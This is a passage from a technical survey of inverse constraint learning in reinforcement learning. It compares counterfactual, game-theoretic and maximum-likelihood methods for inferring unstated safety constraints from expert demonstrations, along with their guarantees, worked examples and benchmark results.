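In a test where a robot arm had to respect an unstated speed limit, this method reached an IoU of 0.87, against 0.77 for maximum likelihood, and broke the limit in 3.5% of steps instead of 28.1%. These figures are averages over eight runs with 30 demonstrations. But the method still forbids a lot of safe behaviour. In a 3D obstacle task, its constraint covered 94% of the truly forbidden points, but only 48% of the points it forbade were truly forbidden. The learner was safe in more than 99% of its steps, partly because it stayed farther from the obstacles than necessary.

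The distance threshold largely determines how much behaviour the method forbids. At zero, it forbids nearly everything missing from the demonstrations. Peng and Billard consider some parameter of this kind unavoidable, because infinitely many constraints fit the same data.

### Counterfactuals from a learned model

All these methods need a learner that breaks the constraint during training, at least in simulation. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate the more rewarding behaviour inside a model of the environment that they fit only to the expert's safe recordings. A positive value of their constraint function ĉ means forbidden, and zero or below means permitted.

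The counterfactual term starts from 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration. The method creates 64 altered versions of the expert's action sequence by adding random noise, and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It scores each version by adding the reward along the way to an estimate of the reward the agent could still receive afterwards, and scores the expert's original actions the same way. If an altered sequence scores higher than the original, training raises the average of ĉ along it above a positive margin.

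This extends the second of Yue and colleagues' conditions from one action to a sequence of 24. If the expert is optimal and both the model and the estimate of later reward are exact, a higher-scoring sequence must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert could have done better by switching to it. The proof guarantees only that at least one step violates the constraint, but the loss raises the average over all 24 steps, so it may also raise the values assigned to safe states along the way.

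The optimality term uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. If the expert could have got more reward by changing its actions slightly in some direction, an active constraint must block that direction. There, the gradient of the reward has to balance the gradient of the constraint, after allowing for the dynamics. The term penalises any imbalance at the expert's recorded steps. It also penalises positive values of ĉ at those steps and keeps ĉ close to zero, so that the network doesn't place the boundary far from the expert. The exact conditions link neighbouring time steps, but training on them produced infinite or undefined losses on two tasks and collapsed the learner's return on the others. The published version therefore approximates them by treating each step separately.

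Zhang and colleagues compare their method mainly with ICSDICE, which learns a constraint from a fixed dataset that may include unsafe behaviour. In four simulated mazes, their method had a mean IoU of 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE. The comparison classed the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so it tests where each method places the constraint, not its size. On five robot locomotion tasks, the policies trained with the new constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations. For an ant with a speed limit, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps. The constraint learner used no unsafe data, but the later policy training used the benchmark's possibly unsafe transitions, after removing those that the learned constraint rejected.

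The ablations show what each kind of evidence contributes. In the table, AUC is the probability that a truly forbidden state scores higher than a permitted one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the average difference between the shares of transitions that the learned and true constraints permit. The figures are means over the five locomotion tasks, and those in the second row come from averaging the published results.

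| Training signal | AUC | Error in the permitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals only | 0.778 | 0.526 |
| Counterfactuals, with expert steps labelled safe | 0.648 | 0.463 |
| Optimality term only | 0.564 | 0.232 |
| Counterfactuals and optimality term | 0.749 | 0.123 |

A constraint learned from counterfactuals alone ranks states well but forbids every transition in the test data. Labelling the expert's steps as safe, as a plain classifier would, helps little, and the constraint still permits less than 10% of the transitions on four of the five tasks. The optimality term places the boundary much better, but the full method is still too strict on all five tasks. On the hopping robot, it permits 24% of transitions, while the true constraint permits 45%.

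### If the expert or the reward is wrong

This kind of inference assumes that the expert would have taken the higher reward if allowed. Suppose the only demonstration in the four-action example shows action 3, which happens about a quarter of the time. Actions 1 and 2 would both have earned more, so the advantage test marks both as forbidden, although action 2 is safe. A reward that leaves out something the expert cares about also causes the test to mark safe actions as forbidden.

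Yue and colleagues assume an optimal expert and leave imperfect ones to future work. Peng and Billard allow for some imperfection through the margin α in their reward filter. In the four-action example, a learner that always takes action 2 earns 1.27 times the expert's average, and one that always takes action 1 earns 1.90 times as much as the expert, so any α between 0.27 and 0.90 would exclude the action-2 learner and keep the action-1 learner. But choosing α requires knowing how imperfect the expert is, and the filter will miss any constraint that reduces the expert's reward by less than the margin.

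The margin also works as intended only when returns are positive. In their second method, Peng and Billard keep a trajectory if (1 − δ) times its return is at least the demonstration's return. In the three-dimensional obstacle task, the return is minus the path length and δ is 0.03. As printed, the formula then admits paths up to about 3% longer than the expert's, the opposite of what they intend, unless their code handles negative returns differently.

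Maximum-likelihood methods are better suited to suboptimal experts, as Peng and Billard acknowledge, because they explicitly model occasional poor choices. Kim and colleagues also prove a guarantee for such experts, using a different formulation.

Zhang and colleagues reply that they don't expect the conditions of their proof to hold exactly, and they check the result directly. On each locomotion task, at least 92% of the sequences that passed the reward comparison contained a real violation. This is encouraging, but they don't report the same figure for the sequences that failed. On one ant task, every sequence that passed had violated the constraint after a single step, so large random changes to the expert's actions may break that constraint regardless of the reward.

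They also replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict it. Violations rose on all five tasks, to about two to six times their previous level. Training the network to also match the gradient of the true reward reduced violations again, but this requires the true reward, so it cannot correct a reward that the designer got wrong.

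## The games behind imitation, inverse reinforcement learning and constraint learning

The methods in the previous section select which of the learner's samples to treat as forbidden. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that skips this step. They describe constraint learning as a game between a *policy player*, which chooses the learner's behaviour, and a *constraint player*, which chooses the cost that best separates this behaviour from the expert's. Imitation and constrained reinforcement learning are similar games. Comparing the three shows when learning a constraint amounts to copying the expert.

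Episodes last a fixed T steps unless otherwise stated. The calculations for the four-action example are elementary algebra and do not come from the papers. The same is true of any consequence drawn from a theorem when no source is named.

### Three games in one notation

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe a large family of imitation methods, including GAIL, as versions of one game. The policy player picks π, an adversary picks a function f from a class F, and they play

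min over π, max over f, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f).

The adversary looks for a reward under which the expert does better than the learner. If F contains the true reward and no f in F does this, the learner earns at least as much as the expert. Swamy and colleagues assume that F is closed under negation (it contains −f whenever it contains f) and that the learner can choose the expert's policy. The value of the game, which is the payoff when both sides play optimally, is then 0. Copying the expert gives a payoff of 0, and no policy can keep the payoff below 0, because the adversary can switch from f to −f whenever the payoff is negative.

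The game also explains why errors compound less in these methods than in behavioural cloning. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the learner is within ε per step of the best possible play, its return over an episode of T steps is at most 2εT below the expert's. For methods that compare actions only in the expert's recorded states, the bound grows with T². With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the first bound is 2 and the second is of the order of 1,000, which is the maximum return for an episode.

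In constrained reinforcement learning, the reward r, the cost c and the budget α are all fixed, and the adversary picks only the multiplier λ. Inverse constraint learning combines the two games. Kim and colleagues start from the problem

minimise J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in F,

where F is now a class of cost functions. The learner should earn as much as possible while incurring no more cost than the expert, whichever cost in F is the true one. Attaching a multiplier to this condition gives the third game in the table.

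| Game | Adversary picks | Payoff, which the policy player minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | f | J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | λ ≥ 0 | −J(π, r) + λ(J(π, c) − α) |
| Inverse constraint learning | c and λ ≥ 0 | J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) |

Kim and colleagues write the last game as a maximum over c and λ of a minimum over π. Its payoff is the imitation payoff with f = r − λc. The adversary cannot choose f freely, because r is fixed and only the cost can vary. Splitting the payoff into its two parts gives

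[J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)] + λ [J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)],

which is the learner's shortfall in reward plus a price on its excess cost.

A learner that copies the expert makes both bracketed terms zero, so the value of this game is at most 0. A value of −0.42 means the learner can earn 0.42 more than the expert. The four-action example has this value when the class contains only costs on action 1, because the learner can then always take action 2.

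The constraint player tries to raise the value, so it benefits from any constraint that removes the learner's advantage over the expert, even one unrelated to safety. In the extreme case, the cost is proportional to the reward. Setting c = r/3 in the example gives costs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the expert's average cost is 0.525. A learner held to this average cannot earn more than the expert. With λ = 3, r − λc is zero everywhere, so the payoff is 0 for every policy and the constraint player can do no better. Yet a learner can satisfy this constraint by taking the forbidden action 52.5% of the time and action 4 otherwise, so the constraint player's best cost can be useless as a safety rule.

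### How the algorithm plays the game

Kim and colleagues play N rounds, starting from any cost c₁ in the class. Each round i has two steps:

1. Constrained reinforcement learning finds the policy π_i that maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c_i) ≤ J(π_E, c_i). The budget is whatever the expert itself incurs under the current cost.
2. The constraint player picks the next cost c_{i+1} to maximise Σ [J(π_j, c) − J(π_E, c)]/T − R(c), where the sum runs over all learners so far and R is a strongly convex regulariser.

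At the end, they keep the cost that does best on validation data. The second step uses *follow the regularised leader*, a standard method for making repeated decisions without knowing what comes next. It picks the cost that would have best separated the past learners from the expert, while the regulariser limits how much the choice can change between rounds.

The four-action example shows why the regulariser is necessary. Suppose there is no regulariser, the class contains every cost between 0 and 1, c₁ is zero everywhere, and the learner maximises reward exactly.

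| Round | Actions with a cost of 1 | Budget | Learner's policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | always action 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | always action 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | always action 2 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.665 | action 1 in 66.5% of cases, otherwise action 3 | 2.33 |

The constraint player finds the true constraint after one round. But by the end of round 3, the learners have taken action 2 twice, while the expert would have taken it 1.996 times on average, so the best separating cost includes action 2 as well. Because the expert often takes action 2, this raises the budget to 0.665. Actions 1 and 2 now cost the same, so the learner uses the whole budget on action 1, which is forbidden but earns more. From then on, the learner returns to action 1 in every third round, and its average violation settles at about 22%. With a suitable regulariser, the cost on action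 2 would rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

The problem in round 4 occurs because the class includes cost functions that are nonzero on some of the expert's actions. If every cost function had to be zero on all of the expert's actions, the constraint from round 2 would remain.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let c* be the true constraint, and suppose that the class contains it. Theorem 3.1 states that at least one round produces a learner π with

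J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) and J(π, c*) ≤ J(π_E, c*) + ε̄T.

The learner earns at least as much as the expert and is nearly as safe. The constraint player's average *regret*, ε̄, is how much more it would have gained, per round and per step, by playing the best single cost ĉ from the beginning. The follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm drives ε̄ towards zero as the number of rounds grows. With T = 1,000 and ε̄ = 0.01, the learner's true cost over an episode exceeds the expert's by at most 10.

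The reward half of the proof shows that the learner earns at least as much reward as the expert. The budget in each round is the expert's own cost, so the expert's policy always satisfies the constraint. The learner chooses the highest-reward policy that satisfies it.

For the safety half, average over the N rounds:

(1/N) Σ [J(π_i, c*) − J(π_E, c*)]

≤ (1/N) Σ [J(π_i, ĉ) − J(π_E, ĉ)]

= (1/N) Σ [J(π_i, c_i) − J(π_E, c_i)] + ε̄T

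≤ ε̄T.

The first inequality holds because ĉ separates the learners from the expert at least as well as any cost in the class, including c*. The equality is the definition of regret. The last inequality holds because each learner stayed within its budget, so no term in that sum is positive. If the average over rounds is at most ε̄T, the value in at least one round is also at most ε̄T.

Kim and colleagues reverse the difference in the last line of this proof, writing J(π_E, c*) − J(π_i, c*) in both the preprint and the published version. As printed, the line would limit how much safer the learner can be than the expert, which is not what the theorem claims. Their proof for several tasks has the terms in the right order.

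Neither half assumes that the expert is optimal. The learner is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert even if the expert earns less reward than it could, as in the four-action example. Kim and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with pointing this out. The safety guarantee is relative to the expert's behavior, so if the expert sometimes breaks the rule, the learner may break it about as often.

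The theorem does not identify the good round. A designer who doesn't know which round that is could pick one of the N learners at random at the start of each episode. The inequalities above hold for the average over rounds, so this mixture earns at least the expert's reward, and its true cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T.

Ren and colleagues prove a similar result for imitation, in which a no-regret player chooses rewards instead of costs. Their learner does not have to be optimal under each reward, as long as it does at least as well as the expert on average. Constraint learning can relax the optimality requirement in the same way, because the proof only requires each learner to earn at least the expert's reward at no higher cost than the expert's. A perfect copy of the expert also meets both requirements in every round. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learner will do no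 worse than a perfect imitator, but not that it will do better or that the learned cost will resemble c*.

The implementation departs from the theory in several ways. Kim and colleagues start each round's policy from a behavioural clone of the expert, which reduces the interaction needed but makes the learner begin close to an imitator. Early in training, a poor cost function can leave the expert with almost no budget, so they add slack and reduce it to zero over time. They also replace the constraint player's optimisation with a regression. The network outputs a cost between 0 and 1, and they train it with squared error towards 1 on the learner's samples and −1 on the expert's.

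The target of −1 lies outside the network's range, which has the useful effect of making the cost zero wherever the expert goes at least as often as the learner. Suppose a state makes up a share e of the expert's samples and a share l of the learner's, the two sets have equal weight, and the network has a separate output for each state. Ignoring the logarithm also applied to the output, the best cost is max(0, (l − e)/(l + e)), or max(0, 1 − 2D*) in terms of the optimal discriminator D*. Applied to actions in the four-action example, the same formula gives action 1 a cost of 1 and the others 0 for the untrained learner, which is the true constraint. But for a learner that always takes action 2, it gives action 2 a cost of 0.20.

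### When "no worse" becomes "the same"

Kim and colleagues distinguish their problem from imitation by its inequality constraints, which require the learner only to be at least as safe as the expert, whereas an imitator has to match the expert under every function in the class. Whether this distinction makes any difference depends on the function class.

Suppose the class contains −c along with c. The learner must then satisfy both

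J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) and J(π, −c) ≤ J(π_E, −c).

The second condition is J(π, c) ≥ J(π_E, c), so the two together require equality. If this holds for every c in the class, the learner has to match the expert under every c, as in the imitation game. Kim and colleagues allow costs between −1 and 1 and do not rule out a class that is closed under negation.

Requiring non-negative costs does not prevent the collapse. With a fixed episode length, J(π, 1 − c) = T − J(π, c), so the inequalities still become equalities if the class contains 1 − c whenever it contains c. The class of all costs between 0 and 1 has this property. So does the class of neural networks with a given architecture and a sigmoid output, because negating the last layer's weights and biases turns ζ into 1 − ζ. In the method of Anwar and colleagues, the penalty that pulls ζ towards 1 breaks this symmetry during training.

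The proof of Theorem 3.1 works for any cost in the class, not just c*. If the class contains all costs between 0 and 1, the mixture of learners therefore exceeds the expert's cost by at most ε̄T under every one of them. The largest such excess, divided by T, is the total variation distance between the mixture's occupancy measure and the expert's. This distance is therefore at most ε̄, and the mixture copies the expert more closely as the constraint player plays better.

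The table shows the best learner in the four-action example for four classes of costs. Each class also contains mixtures of the costs listed.

| Costs in the class | What the learner must satisfy | Best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | never action 1 | always action 2 | 2.00 |
| Action 1, action 4 | never action 1, action 4 at most 9% | always action 2 | 2.00 |
| The same, and their negatives | never action 1, action 4 exactly 9% | action 2 in 91% of cases, action 4 in 9% | 1.82 |
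| Every cost from 0 to 1 | the expert's exact proportions | copy of the expert | 1.58 |

In the third row, the learner has to repeat one of the expert's mistakes, because the negative of a cost on action 4 penalises it for taking action 4 less often than the expert does. Adding the negative of the cost on action 1 changes nothing, because the expert never takes action 1 and the learner can't take it any less often. Requiring equality is harmful only where the expert does something that the learner would benefit from doing less often.

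A restricted class can therefore be closed under negation and still leave the learner a lot of freedom. For instance, if the costs depend only on speed, the learner has to match certain averages of the expert's speed but can choose everything else to maximise reward.

When episodes can end early, the inequalities do not force the learner to copy the expert exactly. If the class contains every cost function with values from 0 to 1, the learner may visit each state-action pair at most as often as the expert does. If all episodes have the same length, visiting one pair less often means visiting another more often, so the learner must match the expert's visit frequencies exactly. If the learner can finish sooner, it may skip part of what the expert does, such as a loop in the route, but it still cannot take a shortcut through states the expert never visited.

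### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

The constraint player and the multiplier are on the same side of the game, and their choices enter the payoff only as the product λc. Hugessen and colleagues use this to remove one of them. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a class of costs that is a convex cone, which for this purpose means a convex class that contains λc for every c in the class and every λ ≥ 0. For such a class, they show that the game has the same value as the simpler one

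max over c, min over π, of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

The proof shows that each value is at least as high as the other. Setting λ = 1 in the original game gives the simpler one, so the original value is at least as high. Any pair of λ and c in the original game corresponds to the single cost λc, which the cone contains, so the simpler value is also at least as high. In the four-action example, a cost of 1 on action 1 with λ = 5.2 becomes a cost of 5.2 with no multiplier, and the learner trains on the same reward.

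This removes the inner optimisation loop that adjusts λ until the learner meets a budget. The learner maximises r − c by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the cost network updates on the difference between the learner's average cost and the expert's. This is inverse reinforcement learning with a fixed term in the reward, and their experiments test whether the simpler procedure works as well.

The set of all non-negative costs is a convex cone, so this part of the theorem is compatible with a network that may only penalise. The other part is incompatible with such a network because it assumes that rewards and costs come from the same vector space, in which each function is a weighted sum of fixed features with weights of any sign. Under this assumption, Hugessen and colleagues prove that any solution of an inverse reinforcement learning problem over the functions f − r also solves the constraint-learning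 problem. They conclude that constraint learning is an instance of inverse reinforcement learning.

The result follows mostly from the assumption that the constraint functions form a vector space. A vector space contains −c for every c, so the inequalities become equalities. This one also contains r, so subtracting r from every function in it gives the same space, and the nominal reward drops out of the problem. Since the weights have no upper limit, the adversary could use any mismatch in the features to raise the payoff without bound, so the learner has to match the expert's average features exactly. This half of the theorem is correct, but it covers the case in which constraint learning has already reduced to imitation.

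A network whose output lies between 0 and 1 cannot produce a cost of 5.2, so it does not represent a cone. Without a multiplier, it can subtract at most 1 from the forbidden action's reward in the four-action example, which leaves that action worth 2, the same as action 2. If the forbidden action earned 4, the network could not deter the learner at all. For this reason, Hugessen and colleagues do not use a sigmoid, and even their clipped version allows costs up to 20.

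They acknowledge that without the upper limit, the regret bound behind Theorem 3.1 no longer applies. The bound requires a compact class, and a cone is not compact because its members can be arbitrarily large. They argue that such bounds often fail anyway when the constraint is a deep network.

Capping the cost restores a guarantee, though a different one. Suppose the constraint player may use any cost mc with c in the original class and m between 0 and M, and each learner maximises r − c_i exactly. Let ρ be the constraint player's average regret per round, this time not divided by T. The argument of Ren and colleagues, applied to the rewards r − c, then shows that the mixture π̄ of all learners satisfies

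J(π̄, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) − ρ,

J(π̄, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ [J(π̄, r) − J(π_E, r) + ρ] / M.

In Theorem 3.1, the excess cost shrinks to zero with the regret. Here some excess cost can remain, because a learner without a budget may accept a penalty if the reward is high enough. In the four-action example, the learner can earn at most 1.42 more than the expert, so with M = 20 and negligible regret it takes the forbidden action at most 7% of the time. A higher cap lowers this limit, but it also increases the constraint player's possible losses, so reducing the regret takes more rounds.

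### Several tasks, one constraint

With a single task, the constraint player may forbid everything missing from the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus encourages this, because the learner then visits every reachable state with some probability. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, in one exact round of training, the optimal classifier gives each state the cost log(ρ_π/ρ_E), which is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the designer later changes the reward, the learner must do the new task without leaving the states that the old task happened to require.

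Demonstrations of other tasks reduce this problem. In the lion example, no walker crosses the lion's bridge in any task. A walker who only wants to reach the goal also never enters the meadow, but one who wants to pick flowers does, which shows that the meadow is permitted.

For K tasks with rewards r¹ to r^K, the same environment and a shared constraint, the game becomes

max over c, min over π¹…π^K, max over λ¹…λ^K, of Σ_k [J(π_E^k, r^k − λ^k c) − J(π^k, r^k − λ^k c)].

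Each of the K tasks has its own learner, expert and multiplier, but all the tasks share one cost. In every round, the algorithm trains all K learners under the current cost, then chooses the next cost by comparing all the learners with all the experts.

Kim and colleagues also change the budget to zero, because nobody knows how much cost an expert would incur on a new task. They discard every cost function under which any demonstrated expert has a positive total cost.

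The effect of this filter depends on whether costs can be negative. If they are non-negative, the remaining costs are zero on everything the experts do, and a learner that satisfies all of them may do anything that some expert did, in any proportion. If costs can take either sign and the class contains all of them, a policy that satisfies every remaining cost must have an occupancy measure that is a weighted average of the experts' measures. This follows from Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities.

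Suppose a second expert in the four-action example always takes action 4, and a new task rewards only action 3, by 1. With non-negative costs, the learner can earn 1 by taking action 3 every time. If signed costs limit it to mixing the two experts, it can earn at most 0.245, by copying the first. The algorithm trains each learner under one cost at a time, so signed costs need not restrict it this severely in practice. But the same restriction appears in a method by Lindner and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues criticise. That method keeps the learner within combinations of the demonstrated trajectories, which removes the need to know the reward but can make the learner perform very badly on a new task.

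Qadri and colleagues describe the reduction to inverse reinforcement learning as a single-task result. It does not carry over directly to several tasks because each task has its own multiplier, so the products λ¹c to λ^K c differ in scale and no single cost can replace them all. Hugessen and colleagues likewise note that using a learned cost on a new task requires a new multiplier.

Using a different multiplier for each task matters mainly for soft constraints, such as a limit on energy use. If each unit of energy earns a reward of 5 in one task and 1 in another, a shared penalty of 2 per unit makes the learner exceed the limit in the first task and use no energy in the second. For a hard constraint with a cost function that is zero on everything permitted, a single multiplier works for all tasks if it is high enough for the task where violations earn the most reward.

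With enough tasks, the guarantee extends to new tasks. Kim and colleagues assume that tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the class of costs is finite, and that for each cost in the class, some policy has a total cost of zero or less. By Theorem 3.5, with high probability, some round produces a cost under which learners on new tasks do nearly as well as the experts on average. Their expected excess cost under c* is at most ε̄T + 3εT, and their expected reward is at most 2εT below the experts', where ε is the error from seeing only K tasks. The required number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate costs and with 1/ε².

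The proof seems to have a gap when costs can be negative. It assumes that the experts' true cost is at most zero on average across tasks, but the algorithm discards any cost function that is positive for even one demonstrated expert. The algorithm could therefore discard the true constraint if some experts slightly exceed it while others stay far enough below it to keep the average at or below zero. The regret argument needs the true constraint to stay in the class. If costs are non-negative, the assumption means that every expert's cost is zero, and the gap disappears.

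Recovering c* itself requires much more. Kim and colleagues treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A constraint separates safe points from unsafe ones by a hyperplane, and enough different experts lying on that hyperplane would determine it. Their lemma requires as many experts as there are state-action pairs, and each must lie in the interior of the set of possible policies, which means it visits every reachable pair with positive probability. An expert under a hard constraint never visits the forbidden pairs, so the lemma cannot apply to rules such as the one about the lion's bridge. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal, since a learner needs correct costs only in the places where optimizing a reward might take it.

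## Experiments that compare constraint networks with discriminators

In theory, constraint learning can reduce to imitation, so only experiments can show whether the choice of network matters in practice. Most of them compare the maximum-likelihood constraint network of Anwar and colleagues with GAIL-Constraint, which gets its penalty from a GAIL discriminator. Both methods receive the nominal reward, and neither network can add to it, because log ζ and −λ(1 − ζ) are never above zero. The experiments therefore compare ways of learning and applying a penalty, and don't test networks that can also increase the reward.

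The table lists the main differences between the methods. The last two rows are the methods of Baert and colleagues and Hugessen and colleagues.

| Method | Training signal for the network | Term added to the nominal reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL-Constraint | cross-entropy | log ζ | no |
| Binary classifier | cross-entropy | −λ(1 − ζ) | yes |
| Maximum likelihood | likelihood, with a pull towards 1 | −λ(1 − ζ) | yes |
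| Causal entropy | gap in average cost | −λc | yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning with a cost | gap in average cost | −c | no |

### Learning a constraint and reusing it on another robot

Anwar and colleagues compared the first three methods on three tasks. LapGridWorld is a track on an 11-by-11 grid, with a reward of 3 for each move onto a marked tile. The designer wants the agent to drive around the track clockwise, but an agent that only maximises the reward steps back and forth on one marked tile. The other two tasks use simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earn reward for the distance they cover. Moving backwards is easier for both robots, so the true constraint forbids positions with x below −3. The expert supplied one run in LapGridWorld, 10 for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant.

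They measured the reward in a version of each task where a violation ends the episode, and counted violations per time step. They published the results as learning curves, without a table of scores, and used 5 random seeds for LapGridWorld and 10 for each robot. GAIL-Constraint and maximum likelihood did equally well and reached the expert's level. The binary classifier did much worse.

The poor result of the binary classifier is informative because it shares its loss with GAIL-Constraint and its policy step with maximum likelihood:

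| Loss for the network | Learner trains on r + log ζ | Learner trains on r − λ(1 − ζ) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | GAIL-Constraint: expert level | binary classifier: much worse |
| Likelihood | no experiment | maximum likelihood: expert level |

Cross-entropy failed with the multiplier but worked with the other policy step, and the multiplier worked with the likelihood, so neither the loss nor the multiplier alone explains the failure. The combination probably fails because cross-entropy leaves the outputs for permitted pairs near 0.5, which is too high to satisfy a budget near zero. The combination in the empty cell, the likelihood with the other policy step, is the one that follows from the maximum-entropy derivation.

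The likelihood method also relied on more supporting techniques. Anwar and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah, with 5 seeds, by switching off the importance weights, the early stopping of the network's updates, or both. They concluded that the method's success depends on both techniques.

Their second experiment reused the constraint from the Ant task on two other robots, again with 5 seeds. Ant-Broken is the Ant with two of its legs disabled. Point is a simple robot rewarded for moving around a circle with a radius of 10 units. For Point, they first retrained the networks using only the Ant's x and y coordinates, since the rest of the Ant's state has no counterpart in Point.

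Only the agents with the maximum-likelihood constraint reached the expert's level. The new agents trained with the networks from GAIL-Constraint and the binary classifier never broke the true constraint, but they earned less reward than an agent trained with no constraint. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these two networks forbid too many state-action pairs.

Another possible explanation is the change in training objective. In the original task, GAIL-Constraint's learner trained on r + log ζ, but all the new agents trained on r − λ(1 − ζ) with a budget of zero. The discriminator was therefore used in the same setup in which the binary classifier had already failed. When ζ is near 0.5, even a safe episode exceeds the budget, and the rising multiplier λ pushes the agent to wherever ζ is highest. The agent would then break no rules and earn very little reward, as in the experiment.

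A fairer test would add log ζ to the new agent's reward, or rescale ζ so that its typical output on the expert's data is 1. The experiment shows that a discriminator's raw output makes a poor cost function, but not whether the discriminator had located the constraint.

### How close the learned constraint is to the true one

Gaurav and colleagues measured the location of the constraint directly. They compared GAIL-Constraint and maximum likelihood with their own method for soft constraints, using 5 seeds and 50 demonstrations per task. The tasks were two 7-by-7 grid worlds, two versions of CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), and the Ant and HalfCheetah robots. For the robots, they moved the boundary from −3 to −1, which makes the task harder.

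The experiments use two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints over an even grid of test points. The second is a Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's visit frequencies, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

| Task | Error: GAIL-Constraint | Error: maximum likelihood | Error: soft constraints | Distance: GAIL-Constraint | Distance: maximum likelihood | Distance: soft constraints |
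|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid world B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| CartPole, stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

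The soft-constraint method had the lowest error on every task. Maximum likelihood located the constraint more accurately than GAIL-Constraint in the grid worlds, but less accurately on the other four tasks. This conflicts with the earlier results on Ant, where maximum likelihood reached the expert's level and produced the only constraint that transferred.

Tuning may explain part of the conflict. Gaurav and colleagues mostly kept the published settings for maximum likelihood and acknowledge that this method may need more careful tuning for each constraint. For their own method, they chose between two budgets on the CartPole and robot tasks. The closer boundary may also have mattered.

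The squared error depends on the level of the outputs as well as the location of the constraint. Suppose a discriminator has converged perfectly, so that it outputs 0.5 for everything permitted and correctly marks whatever is forbidden. Each permitted test point then adds a squared error of 0.25. The next table gives the scores of this ideal discriminator and of two networks that have learned nothing. These scores were calculated from the true constraints and the test points and do not come from the paper.

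| Task | Permits everything | Outputs 0.5 everywhere | Ideal discriminator | GAIL-Constraint | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, move right | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| CartPole, stay in the middle | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Ant | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

GAIL-Constraint scored about the same as the ideal discriminator on the first CartPole task and on Ant. It may have located those constraints well and lost points only for the level of its outputs. A network can reach the same score in other ways, but Gaurav and colleagues also describe its constraints as correct, though diffuse, on every task except the second CartPole task. On that task, it scored no better than a constant 0.5. Maximum likelihood scored 0.41 on Ant, almost exactly the score of a network that permits everything,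 with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. It probably learned hardly any constraint on that task.

The distance between visit frequencies measures imitation, so a learner that obeyed the constraint and earned more than the expert would score worse than a copy of the expert. GAIL-Constraint came closer to the expert than maximum likelihood did on four tasks, and the two were about equal in grid world A. On HalfCheetah, maximum likelihood learned the least accurate constraint but matched the expert's behaviour most closely, although its standard deviation of 4.97 leaves its lead over the soft-constraint method uncertain. Good behaviour in the training task is therefore weak evidence that the network has found the right constraint.

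Gaurav and colleagues also used recordings of drivers on German highways, for which nobody knows the true constraint. All three methods learned that faster cars must leave a longer gap to the car in front. At speeds near 40 metres per second, the soft-constraint method required about 125 to 150 metres between the centres of the two cars, and the other two methods required 160 to 180. Those two methods also assigned a high cost to some very large gaps, which makes no sense as a safety rule. On a second set of recordings, of lane changes, only the soft-constraint method produced a plausible rule, which discouraged sideways movement away from the target lane.

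GAIL-Constraint trained faster than maximum likelihood on all eight tasks. Its average training time on Ant was 2 hours 8 minutes, compared with 6 hours 48 minutes for maximum likelihood. On the lane-change task, its average was under 2 hours, compared with more than 32.

### A shared benchmark and random transitions

Earlier studies built their own tasks and demonstrations, so Liu and colleagues created a common benchmark. It has five simulated robots, a highway-driving task based on real vehicle recordings, and small grid worlds where researchers can inspect the learned constraint. In the robot tasks, the constraint limits the robot's position along one axis, and the robot can earn more reward by crossing that limit. An inverted pendulum, for example, earns more reward on the left side, but the constraint forbids it from going too far left.

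The demonstrations come from experts trained with the true constraint, and only runs that obeyed it were kept. These runs need not earn the highest possible reward, so the learner can score higher than the expert. The benchmark includes GAIL-Constraint, maximum likelihood, a binary classifier and a variational version of maximum likelihood that learns a beta distribution over ζ.

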